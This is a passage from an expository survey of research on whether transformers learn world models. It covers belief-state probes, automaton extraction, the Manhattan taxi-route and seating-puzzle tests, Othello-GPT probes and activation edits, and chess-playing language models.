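They also tested a process with two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore encoded more than its next prediction required. The researchers could recover this information only by combining activations from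 all layers.

The regression is only a linear probe. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network performs the update or whether changing the encoded belief changes its predictions. A negative result would also have been hard to interpret, because a transformer built by hand solves the three-bit process perfectly without encoding belief states in this linear form.

### Costs and the missing rule

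The number of queries L* needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, which is manageable for a small automaton. But L* adds states to account for every irregularity in the network's behaviour, so if the network has not learned a simple rule, the automaton keeps growing until time runs out. Weiss and colleagues report automata with more than 30,000 states. Even an accurate automaton of that size would be little easier to understand than the network.

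Belief states are similarly hard to study in language models. The experiments by Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. In principle, a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could generate any text, but nobody could calculate its exact belief states. A transformer would also have too few activations to encode them all without compression.

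No one knows the correct automaton for natural data either. Ayache and colleagues could compare their weighted automaton for English verbs with the network, but not with an exact rule for English spelling. Counterexamples are still useful if a person can judge them, as with "25.net". But some realistic data do have known rules. In chess or Othello, the board position determines which moves are legal, so researchers can test whether a network keeps track of the position.

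## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

A street map also has exact rules, because a taxi's position determines which way it can go next. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained on taxi routes had learned the map of Manhattan. A world model is whatever in a network tracks the state and rules of the process that produced the data, here the taxi's position and the streets.

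The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a stretch of road from one intersection to the next in one direction. Each training sequence consisted of a start, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The researchers trained networks on three sets of routes:

- 2.9 million shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points
- 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, which they calculated after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic
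- 91 million random routes, in which the taxi took a random street at every intersection and its stopping point served as the destination

For new pairs of start and destination, all three networks produced legal routes 96–99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes produced routes that were the shortest possible 97% of the time. The networks also did well on two common tests. In the next-token test, researchers give a network part of a route and check whether its top prediction for the next move is legal. Nearly 100% of these predictions were legal. In the second test, a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations in 91–99% of cases.

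### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has learned the complete rules if, after every valid sequence, it gives a positive probability to exactly the legal next moves. But a network that is almost perfect on the next-token test may have learned almost nothing. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a move is illegal only if its column is full.

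In a game of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random would nearly always propose a legal move. A column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks and is full only at 1,000, so more than 99% of possible boards have no full column. Similarly, many Manhattan intersections allow the same directions, so a network that confuses two of them may still predict a legal turn.

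### Comparing whole continuations

Telling such states apart requires looking more than one move ahead. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton for a language has one state for each group of sequences that have the same valid continuations. So for any two of its states, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) calls this continuation a distinguishing suffix.

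Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between states q₁ and q₂ as the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, and whose shorter beginnings are all valid from both. For one pair of Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves, the shortest continuation in the boundary has 4 moves and the longest has 30. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the two boards.

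To see how the scores work, suppose the game has only two columns, L and R, with room for two disks each. After the move R, the left column has room for two more disks and the right has room for one. After L, the left has room for one and the right has room for two. Both L and R are legal next moves on either board, so the next-token test can't distinguish the two boards. But placing two more disks on the left is legal only after R, so the boundary is {LL, LRL, RLL}.

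Suppose a network is right about everything after R but makes two errors after L. It rejects LR, which is legal, and accepts RLL, which is not. Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after R and rejects after L. Here it is 2/3, because the network separates the boards on LL and LRL but not on RLL. It rejects LRL after L because LRL begins with LR. Distinction precision is the share of the network's own boundary that actually separates the boards. The network's boundary is {LL, LR}, and LR is legal on both boards, so precision is 1/2. A model that accepts every move has a recall of 0.

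The compression score uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL, which both leave one space in each column. Every continuation should be valid after both sequences or after neither, so the true boundary is empty. The pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score over many pairs.

Real networks give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens had a probability above 1%. In the compression test, they took a pair of routes, generated 30 continuations after one, and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the network rejected any of the continuations.

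### Efficient and random routes

| Training routes | Next-token test | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

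The network trained on random routes was almost perfect at telling different states apart, but it failed the compression test for half the pairs. It scored 100% on compression when tested on continuations of only one move, so the failures appeared only with longer continuations.

The compression test is strict because a pair fails if the network wrongly rejects even one of its 30 continuations. A network that wrongly rejected just 2.3% of continuations would fail about half of all pairs, so a score of 0.50 could result from fairly rare errors. The network trained on shortest routes made errors more often, since its score was already 0.14 with only ten continuations per pair.

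The network trained on random routes probably learned more of the map because its routes were more varied. A shortest route never includes a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so a network trained on shortest routes can give such turns the same near-zero probability as turns into buildings. Random routes include inefficient turns and reach the same intersection in many different ways. Network size and amount of training do not explain why the network trained on random routes learned more than the one trained on noisy routes. Both had 1.5 billion parameters, and the one trained on noisy routes processed more tokens (8.4 billion over five passes, compared with 4.7 billion in one pass). Two networks trained on the board game Othello showed the same pattern, with compression scores of 0.98 for the one trained on computer-generated games and 0.00 for the one trained on championship games.

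Changing the training method has helped much less than changing the data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on the shortest routes and got nearly the original scores (0.11 for compression, and 0.36 and 0.21 for distinction). They then trained another to predict eight moves ahead, with a penalty that kept its predicted activations close to the real ones. This raised the compression score only to 0.14.

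### The reconstructed map and the detour test

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets, and follows 6,400 generated routes one move at a time. If a move is legal, the algorithm adds the real street. If not, it adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets it follow the longest stretch of the remaining route. It allows only one street per direction at each intersection and limits the number and length of the streets.

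For the network trained on random routes, the reconstructed map contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A network that had learned the correct map but made occasional errors might also produce false streets. As a control, the researchers changed a random direction in some correct routes, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the network's map.

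The detour test checks whether a network can recover from unexpected turns. With a fixed probability at each move, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a different legal move, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The replacement was either random or "adversarial", meaning the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

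| Training routes and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest, random detours | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest, adversarial detours | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest, adversarial detours | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, adversarial detours | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

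For the networks trained on efficient routes, replacing one move in a hundred made about a third to a half of the routes fail. The next-token test had not revealed this weakness, but the distinction scores had clearly separated these networks from the more robust one.

### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also applied the scores to eight language models available in 2024, testing them on a seating puzzle. Three people sit in three seats, and statements about them narrow down the possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because B and C can be two seats apart only if they take the two ends. Any further statement should therefore be consistent with both or with neither.

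| Model | Puzzles solved when fully specified | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

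(The paper's text states that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.)

GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but when given two equivalent sets of statements, it often judged the same new statement differently. These scores are weaker evidence about world models than the taxi scores. The researchers had to ask the models in words whether each statement was possible, and they counted a pair of equivalent sets as a failure if the answers differed on any of five statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 0.37. All eight models are also long out of date.

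### A network that had the map but lost its place

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* presented the taxi results to the public as a finding about generative AI in general. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random routes and concluded that it did contain an accurate map.

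The researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. On new routes, the average closest to the network's activations belonged to the correct intersection 99.7% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. With the taxi at one of them, they subtracted its direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct move for the other intersection. It did so in 0% of cases without the edit, and in 8% when the edit used random intersections.

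The activations also encoded how the streets connect. For each compass direction, Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe to predict which intersection a move would lead to. The probes were right 89% of the time for starting intersections they hadn't been trained on. Another signal encoded the direction of the destination. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal, but cut the share of routes that reached distant destinations from 94% to 23%. The network therefore relied on different information to make legal moves and to head toward the destination.

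Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal moves to errors in how the network represents its current position. The directions that represent the 4,516 intersections overlap heavily, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's signal stronger, and the network may output a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. Often this mix-up doesn't cause an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

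The position signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of all situations on ordinary random routes, but 5.4% on routes like the ones used to reconstruct the map, where they accounted for 57% of the failures. They were more common on the reconstruction routes partly because the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, and partly because detours repeatedly sent the taxi away from its destination.

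The compression results have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and 94 pairs failed the test. In all 146 pairs, the activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both routes. When the researchers kept a set of routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. A compression failure is therefore poor evidence that a network does not represent two routes as ending at the same intersection, because it may make errors later, on the way to the destination.

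As a final test, they strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with adversarial detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These improvements support the explanation, but the compression score rose only about a third of the way to perfect.

The two groups partly disagree about what counts as learning the map. Vafa and colleagues require the network to accept all valid sequences and no others, and it failed that test. Beckmann and colleagues show that the network encodes the map and uses it, but not reliably on long routes to distant places. A developer might therefore fix the network by adding such routes to the training data. The finding also reveals a gap in the noise control, which imitated only isolated slips. A network that loses track of its location can make several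 moves in a row that suit a different intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues' results largely support the original conclusion about the other two networks. The probes for the next intersection were right only 24% of the time for the network trained on shortest routes and 12% for the one trained on noisy routes.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The compression and distinction scores depend on the threshold probability above which a token counts as accepted. If a token has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, the pair fails at a 1% threshold, although the predictions are almost the same. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds on smaller samples.

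| Threshold | Compression, shortest routes | Compression, random routes | Distinction recall, random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold, a network accepts almost everything, so it treats equivalent routes alike but no longer separates different states. Vafa and colleagues note that no network did well on every score at any threshold. Still, the network trained on random routes looks considerably better at 0.01% than at the 1% used for the main results. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by searching for sequences that make a model's preferred move illegal, as they have done with chess models.

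A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in the training of a similar network, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.40 when fewer than 2% of its routes stayed on the map. The network often accepted the same wrong continuations after both routes being compared.

The compression score also depends on details of the test. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the random routes for six passes instead of one. They reported a compression score of 0.65 with ordinary training, and 0.71 when the network also learned to predict its own next hidden state. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released networks and got 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than the original network's 0.52. The newer networks did handle adversarial detours better, with success rates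 of 78% and 79%, compared with 63% for the original.

The most basic limit is that researchers must know the true automaton to tell which sequences lead to the same state. Later variants share this requirement. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures how many active neurons two prompts share instead of comparing their continuations, but researchers still have to know whether the prompts lead to the same state. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) uses chess, where researchers can work this out from the rules. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for processes that are partly random and only partly observable, which might eventually support similar scores for less orderly data.

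## Othello-GPT and its internal board

The board game Othello also has exact rules, but a network that follows a game has to track 64 squares instead of one location. The board starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row has an empty square followed by two white discs and a black disc, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the player with more discs at the end wins. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc can change colour many times, so working out which colour a square holds may require knowing most of the earlier moves.

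In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board, the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that C4 is next to C5. The researchers trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of randomly chosen legal moves.

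On new games, the championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the synthetic network's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network on synthetic games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Legal predictions alone don't show that a network has learned the board, since the taxi networks also predicted legal moves almost perfectly and two of them had learned little of the map. Li and colleagues also looked for the board in Othello-GPT's activations.

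### Reading the board from the activations

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at a given layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three options and picks the option with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%.

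| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Synthetic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board, but in a nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation by relabelling each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels was right 99.6% of the time on the synthetic network, compared with 75.0% for one trained on black and white.

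A linear probe can fail to find a disc's colour even if the network encodes both the disc's owner and the player to move. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1, which means m and t are equal. A linear probe that reads m and t computes am + bt + c, which would have to be positive in the two black cases and negative in the two white cases. This is impossible because the results for the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do the results for the two white cases. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, which is close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

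The network's attention also fits the "mine" and "yours" coding. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar probe results, with a linear probe working even on a one-layer transformer.

A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. The nonlinear probe's success also needs reinterpreting, because the probe probably computed each disc's colour itself, from the disc's owner and whose turn it was.

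### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might get label 12 wherever it appeared. These assignments have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

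A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the probe relies on information in the activations rather than its own capacity to memorise.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

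All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the largest one could have done almost as well on random labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy advantage may come partly from making individual words easier to identify.

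*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a check on probe results, although *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. A probe that is poor at memorising could still be good at working out grammar from context.

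Li and colleagues used a different safeguard: they also probed an untrained network. Its activations still carry some information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board from the moves alone should have some success there too. The nonlinear probe's error was 25.4% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the network trained on synthetic games, so training must have made the board much easier to read. This comparison is not conclusive by itself, because an untrained network may scramble the moves too badly for any probe to use them. The linear result of Nanda and colleagues is stronger evidence, because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations and cannot work out the board by simulating the game.

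### Changing a disc in the activations

To test whether the network used the encoded board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a board with one disc changed, and then checked whether the network's predictions were legal on the altered board. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from the altered board B′, and α sets the step size. The researchers had to repeat the edit in several successive layers because, after an edit to a single layer, the next layer sometimes restored the original disc by also drawing on unedited activations from earlier moves.

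Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of the network's most probable moves. The error count is the number of illegal moves in this list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. These two numbers are always equal, because each illegal move takes the place of a legal one. The "without edit" column compares the network's ordinary predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

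| Change to the board | Method | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards | Small steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards | Small steps | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | Addition | 1.99 | 0.11 |

An average of 0.12 errors means at least 94% of the edited predictions were perfect. The unreachable boards are the strongest test, because no legal game leads to them, so the network could not have memorised the right moves. The edits show that the network uses the encoded board to predict moves.

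Li and colleagues also used the edits for attribution. They changed each square of the internal board in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. For the synthetic network, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. For the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as they should for a network that predicts strong players' moves. Like occlusion, the method can miss squares that matter. If a move traps discs along two lines, changing one line leaves the move legal, so neither line looks important.

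In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues checked whether the network kept a second copy of the board. They trained a linear probe on the activations after layer 5, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than random guessing among three options, so that layer apparently held only one linear copy of the board.

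### Evidence for many local rules

The edits do not show how the network works out the board or finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the whole board became readable with the layer where the predicted moves became correct. From about move 30, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer, which suggests that the network does not always work out the whole board first. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use simpler rules that do not need every disc. It still used the board, since edits after move 30 changed its predictions as expected.

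In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argued that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. They described one neuron that, when A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This rule is often right, but it fails when D4 is empty, because playing A4 then flips nothing along that line. Other neurons have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues thought the network had probably learned only a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

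Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the state of every square, the last move and the discs that move flipped. One path through a tree might check whether one square is empty, the next diagonal square is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which is the condition for a legal diagonal move. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

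To test whether the network used these neurons, the researchers chose two patterns that could make the same square legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where only that pattern applied with positions where only the other did. With squares near the centre excluded, the move to that square lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the first group, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

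This work supports local rules more strongly for detecting legal moves than for working out the board. The best-explained neurons were in layers 5 and 6, after the board becomes readable, and mostly detect legal moves. The earlier layers, which work out the board, were harder to describe with short rules. Singh and colleagues also cite later work that found more general "flip" mechanisms, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit the decision trees.

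### Random games and championship games

The compression and distinction scores from the taxi study test for a consistent board without looking inside the network. Vafa and colleagues applied them to both networks. The synthetic network scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

The compression score of 0.00 probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Strong players avoid bad moves, so the championship network can give a legal but poor move a probability below the 1% threshold. Two sequences of moves that reach the same board may also suggest different styles of play. The detour test is more informative because it requires only that the rest of the game be legal. The table shows the share of games that remained legal at each detour rate.

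| Network and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Championship, adversarial | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Synthetic, random | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

The championship network completed every game legally when there were no detours (unexpected moves), probably because its top-ranked moves led to familiar positions. A few detours were enough to make it fail, even though a nonlinear probe could read the board from the network with an error of only 9.4%. A network that encodes most of the board correctly can still fail at Othello because one wrong disc can make an illegal move look legal.

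### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, so the ability to predict legal moves does not depend on one particular transformer design. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Versions pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than those that started from random weights.

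The researchers also wanted evidence that did not rely on probes. They took the final-layer activations of two models, F₁ and F₂, and looked for a matrix W that made WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. In the supervised version, they matched activations from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version had no matching pairs, so they trained a separate network to tell mapped activations from real ones and adjusted W until that network could no longer do so. They then refined the map using the closest matches. The average cosine similarity between mapped and real activations, which is 100% for vectors that point in the same direction, ranged from 72.6% to 97.2% across pairs of models.

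Because this method never uses the correct board, it avoids the worry that a probe has worked out the board itself. But it only compares the models with each other, so two models that had learned the same shortcut could match just as well. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on the synthetic data they still made illegal predictions 27–38% of the time, so their similarity is poor evidence that they had learned an accurate board. Yuan and Søgaard call their results stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but the edits to the activations are more convincing because they test a specific board against specific moves.

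The researchers also offer some direct evidence about the layout. In example positions from two of the models, the square with the representation most similar to the predicted move's was next to it on the board.

### Detecting rule violations

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examines the synthetic network's illegal moves. It divides them into moves on an occupied square, moves on an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. The probability of an illegal move rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. According to the paper's appendix, this is the chance of at least one illegal move by that point. When the network played 1,000 games, choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities, 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move.

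That is about 0.2% per move, still much higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported. The difference is probably mainly because they checked only the most probable move, while random choice occasionally selects an unlikely one. The network gives illegal moves a small probability that the usual test does not measure.

Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves from the activations. Linear probes trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94. The researchers also developed a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the layer-5 activations z move from one turn to the next, dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖, and compares this distance with the average μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for legal games at the same move number:

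gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

The value is high when the activations change less than usual. The detector averages it over four turns, starting with the suspect move, and subtracts its average over the four turns before that move.

This detector's AUC was 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. It was best at detecting moves that trapped no opposing discs (0.76) and worst at detecting moves on occupied squares (0.60). At the threshold the researchers chose, it caught 66% of the illegal moves but also flagged 37% of comparable legal ones. Measuring the distance between sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised the overall AUC to 0.75 for the best of eight autoencoder designs, which is still too low to detect illegal moves reliably.

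The test used illegal moves inserted into legal games, so the detector may perform differently on the network's own mistakes. The link between shorter steps and illegal moves is also only a correlation. Cao and colleagues left open whether pushing the activations in a particular direction would cause the network to break a particular rule.

### Whether a board built from local rules is a world model

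The network trained on synthetic games tracks the state of the board and uses it to predict legal moves, but it may do so with hundreds of separate rules of thumb. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as a world model.

The case in favour is that Othello itself defines a legal move by a list of local conditions. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, the empty square is followed by one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Counting every playable square, direction and length gives 960 such patterns. A network with an accurate detector for each one would identify every legal move, and it would be odd to say that it had not learned the rule. An ordinary program would repeat one short routine for every line, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop like this within a single prediction. One commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues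 suggests that a collection of rules may be close to the best solution available to a transformer. Similarly, the recurrent network that learned parity had many redundant states, but its rule was exactly right.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the proposal that a feature represents something if it plays a causal role in the network's behaviour and helps explain the network's success. The board encoded in Othello-GPT meets both conditions. Editing it changed the predicted moves correctly, even for impossible boards, and all the local rules contribute to a single linear code. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that sophisticated mechanisms in language models coexist with simple heuristics, so finding heuristics does not show that the sophisticated mechanisms are missing.

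The argument against calling these rules a world model is that a world model should explain why a network succeeds in new situations, and a collection of local rules can explain this only where training has covered each part of the board. Someone who understands trapping can apply it to a line they have never seen, but a network with a separate rule for each line has to learn each rule from examples. Some of those rules, like the one for A4, are only usually right. Twenty million random games provide enough examples to make the collection look like a general rule. The championship network, trained on far fewer and less varied games, failed after a few unusual moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) calls this "fractured understanding". It tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, but consists of fragments that each work locally instead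 of a few principles that apply everywhere. Freeborn counts it as a limited form of understanding, well short of the scientific ideal.

The disagreement is partly about whether "world model" refers to the state or to the rules. There is strong evidence that the synthetic network tracks the state, but much weaker evidence that it has a general rule for updating that state. Researchers could test for a general rule by training a network on games in which no disc ever flips along the top row, then checking whether it flips discs there correctly. It should do so if it has learned a general rule for trapping, but not if it has learned separate rules for each line. Removing the games that began with C5 did not test this, because the remaining games still included flips all over the board.

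## Chess models tested with adversarial move sequences

Chess is a harder test than Othello because a network has to track six kinds of pieces that move in different ways, and some moves depend on the history of the game, such as castling, which is legal only if the king has not moved before. Early studies found that sequence models did this well. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on 200,000 games written as pairs of squares, such as "f1b5" for a move from f1 to b5. This notation let them test the model without a probe, by giving it part of a game and the starting square of the next move and checking which destination it predicted. Its first choice was legal 97.7% of the time. It was less accurate at finding all the legal destinations. If a piece had five, for example, the test measured how many of the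 model's top five choices were legal, and the average score on tests of this kind was 85.6%.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted a piece from the model's internal board, much as other researchers had flipped discs in Othello-GPT. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without it, the model often tried to move the missing piece. The Othello network trained on championship games had done poorly, and Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few games.

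### Soundness and completeness

These results describe typical games. Soundness is a stricter requirement, under which the model must choose a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves at least one. A complete model can also produce every legal move. The compression and distinction scores from the taxi study penalise both kinds of failure.

Soundness is a fairer target for a model trained on expert games, because such a model should avoid legal but terrible moves. A theoretical argument that goes back to a 1967 result by Mark Gold also supports this choice. Suppose a learner sees the members of an unknown set one at a time and has to name the set, which is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. An opponent lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "0 and up", then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "−1 and up", then adds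 −2, and so on. The learner has to name each of these sets eventually, since any of them could be the right answer. But the opponent ends up listing every integer, so the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

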